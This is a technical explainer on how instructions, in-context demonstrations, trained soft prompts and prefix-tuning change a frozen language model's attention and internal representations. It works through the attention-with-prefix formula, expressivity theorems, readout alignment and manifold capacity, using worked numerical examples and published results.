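# How in-context demonstrations and trained soft prompts change a language model's internal processing

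## Three ways to give a frozen language model a task

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most users then leave the model frozen, meaning they don't change its weights. They get it to translate, summarise or classify by changing its context, the input that comes before the answer.

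Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made this practice widely known with GPT-3, a model of 175 billion weights. They gave it tasks through demonstrations and instructions. A demonstration is a worked example, an input and its correct output, placed in the context before the new input. An instruction describes the task in words and contains no examples. A third way, introduced in 2021, uses gradient descent to find vectors, rather than words, that steer a frozen model toward a task. Li and Liang (2021) did this in *Prefix-Tuning*, and Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) did it a few months later in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. Lester and colleagues' version is the soft prompt, a short sequence of trained vectors that takes the place of a written prompt at the model's input.

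All three can bring the same frozen model to similar accuracy. That doesn't settle whether they do similar things inside it.

### One task, written out three ways

Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, compared the three on a small classification task: sort a sentence into Joy, Sadness, Fear, Anger or Surprise. One sentence from their dataset, with the label Fear, will do as an example. As an instruction (in slightly different wording from theirs) the task looks like this:

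```
Sort the text into one category: Joy, Sadness, Fear, Anger, Surprise.
Text: Tomorrow's blood test results might reveal something I'm not prepared to handle.
Category:
```

With demonstrations, here two invented ones, it looks like this:

```
Text: The band came back for a third encore and nobody wanted to leave.
Category: Joy
Text: They moved my desk into the corridor without asking me.
Category: Anger
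Text: Tomorrow's blood test results might reveal ...
Category:
```

Nothing in the second version names the task or lists the labels, and two of the five labels are all that appears. Any information about what to do has to come from the pattern of the examples. (Kirsanov and colleagues used between 1 and 40 of them.) A soft prompt of five vectors looks like this:

```
p1 p2 p3 p4 p5 Text: Tomorrow's blood test results might reveal ...
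Category:
```

Each p is a list of 4,096 numbers, and in general it matches no word in the vocabulary.

The prefix is everything before the sentence to be classified, whether that is an instruction, demonstrations or trained vectors. The content tokens are the tokens of the sentence itself. All three versions end with the same colon, so the next token the model predicts is its answer.

### From tokens to an answer

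The forward pass is the computation that turns such a context into a prediction. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it for the decoder-only transformer, the architecture of GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the emotion experiments, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 entries.

First the model looks up each token in an embedding table and replaces it with that token's vector. This vector starts the residual stream at the token's position: a running vector to which every layer adds its output. If xᵢ is the vector at position i, one layer performs two additions:

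xᵢ ← xᵢ + attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ ← xᵢ + MLP(xᵢ)

The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads, and a head at position i computes a weight for every position j up to and including i:

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( (xᵢQ) · (xⱼK) / √dₕ )

Q and K are frozen matrices and dₕ is the size of the head's internal vectors. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The head then adds Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼVO to the stream at position i, where V and O are two more frozen matrices. In words, the head compares position i with everything before it, and copies over a transformed mixture of what it finds there. (Rescaling steps called layer normalisation come before each block; the formulas leave them out.)

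The sum never runs past position i, a restriction called causal masking. As a result, only the last position, the colon after "Category", can draw on the whole context, and the states at the prefix positions do not depend on the sentence that follows them.

After the last layer, the model uses only h, the final state at the last position. In a step called the readout, it multiplies h by the unembedding matrix U, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score is the dot product of h and that token's vector, so the score for "Fear" is h · u_Fear. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Kirsanov and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the first token of the right label had the highest score in the entire vocabulary. If the right label was "Fear", a model that scored it above the other four labels but below "The" got the sentence wrong.

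### Two routes from the prefix to the answer

A prefix can affect h only through attention, and there are two ways for that to happen.

The content tokens can attend to the prefix. This adds information from the prefix to the residual streams at "blood", "test" and "results", which changes how the sentence is encoded. When the last position later attends to those tokens, it receives the changed encoding.

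The last position can also attend to the prefix directly. This adds a fixed bias towards certain labels, but it also changes the last position's own vector. That changes the product xᵢQ in later layers, and so which content tokens the last position attends to and how strongly. A prefix can therefore change what the last position gathers from a sentence even if the encoding of that sentence stays the same.

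Li and Liang designed their method with two routes in mind: the trained activations can affect the output directly, or they can change how the model encodes the input. In one experiment, they used GPT-2 Medium to turn tables of restaurant data into text, and moved the activations from before the input to between the input and the output, where they can no longer affect the encoding. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference texts, was 69.7 for the original position and 67.9 for the best variant in the middle. Li and Liang attribute the drop to the loss of the encoding route. If they are right, the direct route was enough for most of the performance on this task. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use soft prompts to pass on skills from models trained by reinforcement learning. They blocked each route in turn by masking attention,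 and found that either one alone preserved part of the prompt's effect.

Because the routes have effects in different places, Kirsanov and colleagues recorded two quantities at every layer. The sentence-level state is the average of the residual-stream vectors over the content tokens. The last-token state is the residual-stream vector at the final position. A prefix that works through the content tokens must change their vectors, and a large systematic change should show in the average. The direct route alone does not change the sentence-level state.

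### What training a soft prompt involves

Let d be the length of the model's embedding vectors and let X be the n × d matrix of embeddings for an input of n tokens. A soft prompt of length l is an l × d matrix P. The model runs on the stacked matrix [P; X], which has l + n rows, and treats the rows of P like any other embedded tokens. Training looks for the P that minimises the cross-entropy loss over labelled examples (X, y):

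P* = argmin over P of the average of −log p(y | [P; X])

The loss is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. Backpropagation computes how the loss would change with each entry of P, the optimiser adjusts P slightly, and the cycle repeats. The model's weights are used in the calculation but stay fixed. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) contrasts this with LoRA, which places small trainable matrices inside every layer. The error signal for a soft prompt must pass back through all the frozen layers before it reaches any trainable parameters, which makes a soft prompt a weaker way to adjust the model than LoRA.

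Training rewards a better final answer, however the model reaches it. The loss has no term for the sentence-level state or any other intermediate state, so we can't tell from the objective alone what a soft prompt does to the layers in between.

For the emotion task, Kirsanov and colleagues trained prompts of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 vectors on 500 labelled sentences, with 30 passes through the data. Every vector started as a copy of the embedding of the word "Category". The five-vector prompt has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 trainable numbers, while the model's 8 billion parameters stay frozen.

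An instruction of l tokens is mathematically a soft prompt of length l whose rows equal the embeddings of those tokens. Training can give those rows any other values. Both enter the model as input embeddings, so any difference between a soft prompt and an instruction of the same length comes from the values that training selects. Demonstrations also differ from soft prompts in length. Forty examples take up hundreds of positions, while a soft prompt of five vectors takes up five.

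Like a soft prompt, Li and Liang's prefix-tuning reserves positions ahead of the input, but it trains separate vectors for those positions at every attention layer. With a soft prompt in a decoder-only model, the frozen lower layers compute the states at the prompt positions in layer 10 from P, whereas prefix-tuning sets those states directly. Prefix-tuning can therefore imitate any soft prompt of the same length, but a soft prompt can't imitate every prefix of that length.

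The extra freedom mattered a lot in Li and Liang's experiments. When they trained only the input embeddings, in effect a soft prompt, their best BLEU score on the restaurant data was 62.2, compared with 69.7 for prefix-tuning. Lester and colleagues then found that the input layer is enough if the model is large. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, soft prompts for the 11-billion-weight version of T5 matched the results of retraining all its weights. (T5 has a separate encoder without causal masking, so the prompt's positions can attend to the input there.) A finding about prefix-tuning may still not hold for soft prompts, and both are limited in what they can do inside an attention layer.

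### Separable states that the readout still confuses

Low accuracy on the emotion task can have two causes, which Kirsanov and colleagues describe as poor representation quality and poor readout alignment. In the first case, the last-token states for Joy and Fear sentences are too mixed together for any simple rule to separate them. In the second, the states are well separated, but along a direction that the readout doesn't use.

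A toy model with two-dimensional states shows the second case. Let the unembedding vectors be u_Joy = (1, 0) and u_Fear = (−1, 0). The readout then answers "Joy" whenever the first coordinate is positive and ignores the second. Suppose two Joy sentences end in the states (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and two Fear sentences in (1, −2) and (−1, −2). The horizontal axis separates the classes perfectly. The readout gets half of them wrong:

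| True class | State | Joy score | Fear score | Answer | State after a quarter turn | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 | Joy | (2, −1) | Joy |
| Joy | (−1, 2) | −1 | 1 | Fear | (2, 1) | Joy |
| Fear | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 | Joy | (−2, −1) | Fear |
| Fear | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 | Fear | (−2, 1) | Fear |

Rotating all four states clockwise by 90 degrees makes every answer correct. The rotation doesn't change U, the distances between the states, or how separable the classes are. If the Joy states had instead been (1, 2) and (−1, −2) and the Fear states (1, −2) and (−1, 2), no straight line would divide the classes, and no rotation would help.

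Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, turn this into a theorem. For a direction u, let S(u) be the share of states on the correct side of the boundary through the origin perpendicular to u, and let S* be the highest value over all directions. With two classes, the model's accuracy can't exceed S*. Accuracy reaches S* when the best direction points along the difference between the two labels' unembedding vectors and no other token outscores both labels. In the toy model, S* is 1, but S along the label difference is only 0.5 until the states turn.

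The same thing happens in real models. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, ran 2,048 restaurant-review prompts, each with eight demonstrations, through the model OPT-2.7B and plotted the final states in two dimensions. Positive and negative reviews formed distinct clusters, but the boundary implied by the words "positive" and "negative" separated them poorly, so the standard readout failed to use information that was in the final state. They then ignored the label words, averaged the final states of each class over 16 labelled prompts, and gave every new prompt the label of the nearest average. Across six models and ten datasets, this beat the strongest competing method by roughly 20%.

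### What "only the readout" can mean

Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that soft prompts succeed mainly by improving the match between the model's states and its readout, and that they do little to reorganise the representations. Since the readout matrix U is frozen, the claim must be that the soft prompt changes the last-token state in the late layers, which brings the class differences into line with U. Some related methods do train an output layer, including WARP (also from 2021), which Lester and colleagues describe.

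Change in the late layers proves little on its own, though, because ordinary instructions also have their largest effect on the last-token state near the output. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, swapped one written instruction for another in six language and vision-language models and measured how far the last-token state moved. The shift was small but never zero in the early layers and grew almost steadily with depth. Practically any prefix changes every later vector at least slightly, so if any difference counts, a soft prompt trivially changes the intermediate representation.

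A trained soft prompt may make the five kinds of sentence easier to tell apart by emotion in the sentence-level states of the early and middle layers. Or it may leave their arrangement there roughly unchanged and improve accuracy later, at the last position. In that second case, the late last-token states may rotate into line with U, as in the toy model, or they may also become more separable, which would still be a change of representation. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases, so telling them apart requires a measure of separability that doesn't use U, such as the manifold capacity that Kirsanov and colleagues compute at each layer.

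## What a prefix can change inside the attention layers

A prefix can influence later tokens only through attention heads. Its effect on one head is simple enough to work out exactly, and the result applies to demonstrations, instructions and soft prompts.

### One head with a prefix in front

Take a head at position i. Before the softmax normalises them, its weights on the content tokens are

wᵢⱼ = exp( (xᵢQ) · (xⱼK) / √dₕ )

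Without a prefix, the head's attention from position i to token j is aᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / C, where C is the sum of the weights on all content tokens up to position i. The head's output is tᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼVO.

Now place l vectors s₁, …, sₗ before the input. The head gives the k-th of them the weight pₖ = exp( (xᵢQ) · (sₖK) / √dₕ ), and these weights add up to P. The weights on the content tokens stay as they were, because they depend only on xᵢ and xⱼ. But the softmax now divides by C + P, which covers content and prefix together:

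new attention to token j = wᵢⱼ / (C + P) = (1 − a) · aᵢⱼ, with a = P / (C + P)

new output = (1 − a) · tᵢ + Σₖ bₖ · sₖVO, with bₖ = pₖ / (C + P)

Here a is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, and the bₖ add up to a. The new output is the old output scaled down, plus a weighted sum of the prefix values sₖVO.

In the following example there are two content tokens and one prefix vector, and the value vectors have two entries:

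| | Weight | Attention without prefix | Attention with prefix | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First content token | 3 | 0.75 | 0.375 | (4, 0) |
| Second content token | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | (0, 4) |
| Prefix vector | 4 | – | 0.5 | (2, 6) |

The prefix receives half the attention, so the weight on each content token is halved. The first content token still receives three times as much attention as the second. The output moves from (3, 1) to (2.5, 3.5), which is half the old output plus half the prefix value.

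Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) built a theory of prompting on this formula in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*. They write that if "tomato" attends most to "salad" in a sentence, "no prefix can change that." They also tested the formula on LLaMA by adding a one-vector prefix to its first layer. In the head they plotted, the attention over the content, rescaled to sum to one, was the same with and without the prefix, and the head's output matched the prediction.

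(The formula appears with a mistake in Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*. Their third equation leaves the content weights out of the denominator of bₖ. Taken literally, the prefix would then receive all of the attention for every input, 4/4 in the example instead of 4/8, and the old output would vanish. Their second equation has the full denominator, so this is probably a slip.)

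The derivation assumes that the content vectors entering the layer are the same with and without the prefix. This is true in the first layer, at least in models like Llama that encode the distance between tokens rather than their absolute position. The assumption generally fails in later layers, which causes much of the disagreement about what prefixes can do.

### A bias with few directions

With one prefix vector, the added term is b₁ · s₁VO. The vector s₁VO is the same for every sentence and every position, and the input determines only how much of it the head adds. Petrov and colleagues therefore call the effect a bias in a fixed direction. With several prefix vectors, the added term lies in the span of the vectors sₖVO, so a soft prompt of five vectors restricts the term to at most five dimensions in each head. Forty demonstrations fill hundreds of positions, more than the 128 numbers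 in a value vector of a Llama 3.1 8B head, so the number of prefix positions hardly limits what demonstrations can add.

Trained prefixes seem to use fewer directions than their vectors make available. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix for GPT-2 on a dataset of texts labelled by emotion, then recorded how the last input token divided its attention among the ten positions. In layer 1 the division was nearly constant across inputs, so the ten vectors acted like a single one. In layer 3, the attention to three of the positions varied a good deal. Wang, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where most of the difference between the attention outputs with and without a 32-vector prefix lay along a few directions.

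Petrov and colleagues suspect that each vector must both attract attention through K and supply a useful direction through V, and that these two requirements compete. This explanation fits a soft prompt, or a version of prefix-tuning that trains the input to each attention layer. It fits Li and Liang's original method less well, because they train the keys and values separately.

### How freely each method can choose its vectors

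The formula holds for any vectors sₖ. What distinguishes the methods is which vectors they can put there.

A hard prompt, which is written in words, can use only the embeddings of the vocabulary. A soft prompt can use any vectors, but only at the input, while prefix-tuning can use any vectors at every layer. Prefix-tuning is therefore the most expressive of the three, followed by soft prompts and then hard prompts.

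Li and Liang proposed this order in 2021, based on their experiment with restaurant data. When they trained only the input embeddings, one vector gave a BLEU score of 48.1, ten gave 62.2 and twenty gave 61.9, all well below prefix-tuning. Going from ten to twenty didn't help, so adding vectors at the input didn't make up for having none in the deeper layers. These results come from one small model, though, and Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts do much better in large ones. The order also concerns what the best possible vectors can do, and gradient descent may not find those vectors.

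In principle, one trained vector can select among far more outputs than one ordinary token can. Petrov and colleagues prove that for any vocabulary of V tokens and any length N, there is a transformer that can generate all Vᴺ possible sequences, depending only on one trained vector placed in front. Changing one ordinary token can produce at most V sequences, because a deterministic model's whole output follows from that token. With a vocabulary of 10 and sequences of length 5, the vector can produce 100,000 different sequences, while the token can produce at most 10.

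The proof builds the transformer by hand. The trained vector has N entries, one for each token to be written, in order. One attention head copies the vector, another marks the current position, and the MLP reads the marked entry. A second theorem extends the result to rules that assign an output token to each input token. With a vocabulary of V tokens, one trained vector can select any of the Vⱽ such rules, while one ordinary token can select at most V.

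A trained model can use some of this freedom too. Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens in turn and got 24,426 different completions. By varying a single input vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences without searching exhaustively.

But the transformers in these proofs work as lookup tables. Their weights are chosen to read an answer out of the prefix, and their attention doesn't depend on the content of the input. When someone trains a soft prompt for a model like Llama, the weights are already fixed. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) also construct a transformer that a suitable soft prompt can make approximate any reasonably smooth sequence-to-sequence function. They then take a single transformer layer as given, under some mild conditions on its weights, and construct a dataset of two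 examples that no soft prompt of any length can make it reproduce.

Both inputs in that dataset end in the same token, so the head uses the same query at the last position, and the weighted sum of the prefix values points in the same direction for both. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues choose the targets so that the direction one example needs would produce the wrong output for the other. When they trained soft prompts on three datasets of this kind, adding more vectors stopped reducing the error after the prompt reached a certain length. Retraining the MLP brought the error almost to zero.

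The prompts in the emotion task all end in the same colon, so in the first layer, the prefix's contribution at that colon has the same direction for every sentence of a given length. This restriction doesn't apply to later layers, where the state at the colon depends on the sentence.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a further limit on hard prompts. For certain sets of questions, changing a written prompt cannot bring any transformer to a given loss on every possible set of answers if the prompt's length can grow only polynomially with the length of the answers. The paper contrasts this with earlier proofs that soft prompts can make a suitable transformer memorise any finite dataset.

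### Selecting an old skill and learning a new one

If a prefix can't redirect attention in a given model, why does prompting work so well? Petrov and colleagues answer that pretraining has already taught the model many skills, and that the bias selects or combines them. What a prefix cannot do, on their account, is teach a task that needs a new attention pattern. They tested this on small transformers that they trained from scratch on number sequences:

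| Model and what it first learned | New goal | Accuracy with prefix-tuning | Accuracy with trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head; ascending sort | Descending sort | 0% | 85% |
| 1 layer, 4 heads; four tasks | Any one of the four | 90–98% | High |
| 40 layers, 4 heads; four tasks | Sort, then add one | 93% | – |
| 40 layers, 4 heads; four tasks | Double histogram | 1% | – |
| 4 layers, 4 heads; four tasks | Double histogram | 0% | 92% |

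In the sorting experiment, the model learned to sort ten digits between 0 and 7 into ascending order and did so without error 91% of the time. Its one attention head attends mainly to the smallest digits when starting an ascending list, but a descending list has to start with the largest. Retraining all the weights for descending order reversed the attention pattern. With a one-vector prefix, the head kept attending to the small digits, and the model never produced a correct descending list. A longer prefix would also have left the ratios of attention among the digits unchanged.

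The four-task model learned to sort digits in either direction, to add one to every digit and to add two. Its training data showed each task equally often, with nothing to indicate which one to perform, so it picked more or less at random and got each task right about a quarter of the time. A trained prefix raised this to between 90% and 98%. The necessary attention patterns already existed in this model, as different heads had specialised in reading the digits in order, smallest first or largest first.

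Petrov and colleagues think that the attention layer works on all the tasks in parallel and stores the results in different directions of the residual stream. Another direction would then determine which result the MLP writes out, and the prefix would push the state along that direction. Their plots of the attention output at the last input position fit this idea. Without a prefix, the output had no visible relation to the task the model went on to perform, but when each task had its own prefix, the same inputs fell into separate clusters.

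The 40-layer model was given two tasks it had not learned. The first, sorting and then adding one, combines two tasks it had learned, and a ten-vector prefix reached 93%. The second, double histogram, replaces every digit with the number of times it occurs, so 3 1 3 0 becomes 2 1 2 1. The model must find other copies of the same digit and count them, and the prefix reached 1%. Two layers with two heads are enough to solve this task exactly, so the task itself isn't hard.

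The prefix doesn't fail for lack of trainable parameters either. Petrov and colleagues trained a four-layer model in the same way, then applied LoRA to its MLPs alone and reached 92% on the double histogram. A twelve-vector prefix with the same number of trainable parameters reached 0%.

This comparison also conflicts with the simplest version of their theory, that a prefix is limited only because the attention matrices are frozen. LoRA on the MLPs leaves Q and K frozen in every layer, just as a prefix does, yet it taught the model a task that is supposed to need new attention patterns. A modified MLP can transform each token's state in a new way that depends on the state's content, which changes the next layer's attention. A trained prefix vector, by contrast, interacts with each content vector only through one number, the match (xᵢQ) · (sₖK), and everything after that happens in frozen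 weights.

How much the conclusion limits large models depends on what counts as a skill. Petrov and colleagues point out that transformers can learn to fit linear models to examples in the context, for instance by imitating gradient descent. A model with such a general ability can handle a rule it has never seen, and in their terms it is still using a pretrained skill. Large language models have many more skills to draw on than a model that has only learned to sort numbers, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how strongly their limits apply to them.

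### Attention patterns from the second layer on

A prefix leaves the ratio of attention weights between two content tokens unchanged only if the states entering the layer are the same as they would be without the prefix. This condition fails after the first layer, because the state at every position that attended to the prefix now includes information from it.

Petrov and colleagues work out what follows for the second layer, in a simplified model without MLPs or residual connections. Let μ = s₁VO be the prefix value in layer 1 and let aᵢ be the share of attention that position i gives to the prefix there. Position i then enters layer 2 as (1 − aᵢ)tᵢ + aᵢμ. Write m(u, v) for the match between a query made from u and a key made from v, using layer 2's frozen matrices. The match between positions i and j becomes

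(1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ) · m(tᵢ, tⱼ) + aᵢ(1 − aⱼ) · m(μ, tⱼ) + aⱼ(1 − aᵢ) · m(tᵢ, μ) + aᵢaⱼ · m(μ, μ)

The product m(tᵢ, tⱼ) is the match without a prefix. The term with m(μ, tⱼ) comes from the changed query. It makes the attention from position i also depend on how well each content token matches μ, which varies between tokens. The term with m(tᵢ, μ) comes from the changed key. Because of it, a content token that absorbed a lot of the prefix can receive more or less attention.

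These two terms correspond to the two routes from the prefix to the answer. If only the last position attends to the prefix, aⱼ is zero for the content tokens, so only the query changes. The keys change only if the content tokens have attended to the prefix.

Either term can reverse which of two content tokens gets more attention. Suppose a head in layer 2 gives the tokens unnormalized weights of 3 and 1 when there is no prefix. If a prefix raises the second token's match score by 2.2, that token's weight grows by a factor of e²·², or about 9. The weights become 3 and 9, so the second token's share of the attention between the two rises from 0.25 to 0.75.

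The claim in the paper's abstract that these methods "cannot change the relative attention pattern over the content" is too strong for a model with more than one layer, as the paper's later derivation shows. Petrov and colleagues then make the weaker claim that a prefix still can't change the matrices that compare one content token with another, whereas retraining can. They expect deeper models to remain limited for this reason. The double histogram result supports them, since the prefix failed on that task in a 40-layer model. But this is evidence from one task, and no theorem rules out that a prefix could teach new patterns to some other deep model.

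Wang, Chauhan and colleagues prove that a deep network is invertible if none of its attention blocks or MLPs can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of one or more. Two different inputs then never produce the same output, so no prompt can teach a task in which they should. For attention, the bound on the stretching grows with the size of the prompt vectors. When they trained a soft prompt for LLaMA-7B on a language-understanding task, the size of the vectors kept rising until the loss levelled off. They take this as a sign that training works against the limit on what a prompt can teach, but it doesn't establish that LLaMA meets the theorem's conditions.

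Wang, Chen and colleagues raise the objection from depth directly against Petrov and colleagues, and examine attention in larger models. They trained prefixes for Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels. They then removed the prefix positions from the final layer's attention weights, rescaled the rest to sum to one and plotted the result. The pattern over the real tokens differed clearly from the original model's. They plotted only one example from GoEmotions and one from a set of banking queries, and they give no figure for the size of the change. Still, one clear case is enough to refute the claim that such a change cannot happen.

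Their numerical measurement relates less directly to attention. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the states in layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with and without a prefix. CKA is high when inputs that lie close together in one set of states also lie close together in the other, and it equals 1 if one set is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. The inputs came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions unrelated to the training task.

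| Method | CKA with the original model |
|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.998 |
| PrefixMemory-Tuning | 0.943 |
| Prefix-tuning, 16 vectors | 0.880 |
| Prefix-tuning, 32 vectors | 0.824 |
| Prefix-tuning, 64 vectors | 0.796 |

Wang, Chen and colleagues' methods modify nothing outside the attention block, but this doesn't justify their treating these numbers as a close approximation of changes in the attention pattern. A prefix that left every attention ratio intact would still change the states, and the MLPs would distort those changes as they passed them on.

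CKA subtracts the average state before comparing states, so adding the same vector to every state would leave it at 1. A value of 0.82 therefore means that the prefix changed how the inputs lie relative to each other in the middle of the network. This change may not help, since LoRA barely altered the arrangement and led to much better accuracy. A soft prompt can't set the states in the middle layers directly, so it may well change them less than prefix-tuning does.

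### The trade-off between prefix and input

Wang, Chen and colleagues have their own explanation for the weakness of prefix-tuning in recent models. They trained on one example per class, with 32 prefix vectors per layer, and averaged over five runs. Prefix-tuning did worse than LoRA on every dataset:

| Dataset | Model | Prefix-tuning | LoRA | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | Llama 2 7B Chat | 5.6% | 36.2% | 45.2% |
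| GoEmotions | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 21.2% | 26.8% | 37.3% |
| DBpedia (14 topics) | Llama 2 7B Chat | 61.3% | 90.1% | 92.7% |
| DBpedia (14 topics) | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 82.0% | 89.5% | 96.9% |
| Date questions (6 answers) | Llama 2 7B Chat | 21.3% | 67.4% | 71.2% |
| Date questions (6 answers) | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 52.0% | 61.4% | 76.6% |

They trace the problem to the factor (1 − a). The attention weights on the prefix and the input sum to 1, so more attention to the prefix means less to the input. If every position had the same weight, a 32-vector prefix would take 80% of the attention with an 8-token input, half with a 32-token input and about 3% with a 992-token input. They argue that when either the prefix or the input is much longer than the other, the shorter one has little influence.

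PrefixMemory-Tuning, the paper's alternative to prefix-tuning, moves the trained part out of the softmax. Its output is tᵢ + φ(xᵢQ)M, where tᵢ is the original attention output, φ is a fixed non-linear function and M is a trained matrix. tᵢ keeps its full weight however large the added term becomes. This method outperformed prefix-tuning in every comparison in the table.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the trade-off, because the new method changes two things at once. It ends the competition for attention and replaces a small set of prefix vectors with a much more flexible matrix. Wang, Chen and colleagues say that the matrix adds expressive power, and they found that its effect on the final layer spreads over many more directions than a prefix's does. The better accuracy could come from either change, and testing a version that ended the competition but kept the ordinary prefix vectors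 would separate their effects.

The calculation with equal weights also leaves out the effect of training. In the first example, one prefix vector took half the attention from two content tokens because its weight was 4. Prefix vectors can be trained by gradient descent to match the model's queries well, so a short prefix doesn't necessarily get a small share of the attention. Even when a head gives most of its attention to the prefix, the residual stream still carries the input's own vector past that head.

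Older results from Li and Liang only partly fit the trade-off. The best prefix length was about 10 for turning tables into text and about 200 for summarising news articles, which are far longer than the tables. This fits, because longer inputs should need longer prefixes if the two compete. But beyond those lengths, performance dropped slightly while the training loss kept falling, and Li and Liang conclude that the longest prefixes were overfitting. If those prefixes had been overriding the input, the training loss should have worsened too.

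Yu and colleagues prove a version of the trade-off for prompts in ordinary words. They fix a transformer and let the lengths grow. If the answer becomes much longer than the prompt, the prompt's effect on the average loss per token shrinks towards zero, because the prompt has little effect on the later parts of the answer. If the prompt becomes much longer than the query and answer, the model responds almost identically to any two queries with the same length and last token. In at least some transformers, prompts whose length stays in proportion to the answer can avoid both problems. These results describe limits, so they can't be used to predict the length at which either problem would appear in a model like Llama.

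### One formula for all three kinds of prefix

Causal masking makes the states at the prefix positions independent of the input that follows. The vectors sₖ are therefore constants at every layer, for every kind of prefix. The head's output is (1 − a) times what it would be from the current content states alone, plus a weighted sum of fixed values. The states are not constant for an instruction or soft prompt placed after the input, because they then depend on the input. The formula applies equally to forty demonstrations, a one-line instruction and five trained vectors, so it can't by itself explain why their effects differ.

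The explanation must lie in what the prefix states contain, how strongly later tokens attend to them, and which tokens do so. The three kinds of prefix differ greatly in what their states can contain. In a prompt with demonstrations, the state at the word "Joy" already includes information from the sentence before it, so later tokens that attend to it can receive information about how a sentence relates to its label. The vectors of a soft prompt can attend only to one another, so whatever they contribute must come from their trained values and from how the frozen layers transform those values.

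The formula also doesn't determine whether a prefix makes the emotions easier to tell apart. Suppose the prefix takes the same share of a head's attention and adds the same vector for every sentence. The head's outputs then all shrink by the same factor and shift by the same amount, so a straight boundary can separate Joy from Fear exactly when one could without the prefix. A prefix can improve the separation only if its effect varies between sentences. That variation can come from differences in the prefix's share of attention, from the non-linear MLP, or from changed attention in a later layer. Even a soft prompt of one vector can use all three.

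## Measuring representation separately from readout

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied two readouts to the same state. They fed "The keys to the cabinet" to an early training checkpoint of the language model Pythia-1B and kept the final state. The checkpoint's own readout scored "is" above "are". When they multiplied the same state by the unembedding matrix from the end of training, "are" scored higher. The state already distinguished a plural subject from a singular one, but the early readout's scores did not reflect this.

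A token's score is h · u, so between two runs it changes by

Δh · u + h · Δu + Δh · Δu

A soft prompt leaves u unchanged, so only Δh · u remains. That term mixes classes moving apart with states turning towards u, two effects that manifold capacity is meant to separate.

### Clouds of points in too many dimensions

Kirsanov and colleagues tested 500 sentences, 100 for each emotion. At each layer, the model represents each sentence as a vector of 4,096 numbers. The 100 vectors that share a label form a cloud of points called a class manifold. The term comes from research on perception, where a manifold is the set of all neural responses to one object, such as a dog seen from every angle.

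An obvious test is whether a flat boundary can separate the Fear cloud from the other four. With this many dimensions it practically always can. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, start from a formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965. There are 2ⁿ ways to divide n points between two labels. Unless the points are specially aligned, a flat boundary through the origin of a D-dimensional space can produce

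2 · [ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, D−1) ]

of these divisions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. For four points in two dimensions this gives 2 · (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 divisions. The share is always one half when n = 2D, and it reaches 100% once D is at least n. So 500 points in 4,096 dimensions are separable even if someone assigns the labels at random.

### Manifold capacity

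Manifold capacity makes the test harder by compressing the states into fewer dimensions. Kirsanov and colleagues define it through the following steps:

1. Pick one of the P classes at random. Give its points the value y = 1 and all other points y = −1.
2. Fill a matrix S of D rows and 4,096 columns with random numbers from a normal distribution, and replace each state x with Sx, a list of D numbers.
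3. Check whether any vector w satisfies y · (w · Sx) ≥ 0 for every point. If so, a flat boundary separates the chosen class from the rest.
4. Repeat with new classes and new matrices. The share of successes is F(D).
5. Find the critical dimension D*, where F(D) rises most steeply from 0 towards 1. The capacity is P / D*.

Suppose the five emotions give these success rates (the numbers are invented):

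| Dimensions kept | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(D) without a prefix | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| F(D) with a prefix | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1 |

If F rises most steeply where it passes one half, D* falls from 10 to 5. The classes then stay separable in half as many dimensions, and the capacity doubles from 5/10 = 0.5 to 5/5 = 1.

In *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, Mamou, Le and colleagues (2020) gave every manifold a random label instead of setting one class against the rest. They sampled 20 points per manifold, tried 51 random labellings at each candidate dimension, and searched for the dimension at which half of the labellings were separable.

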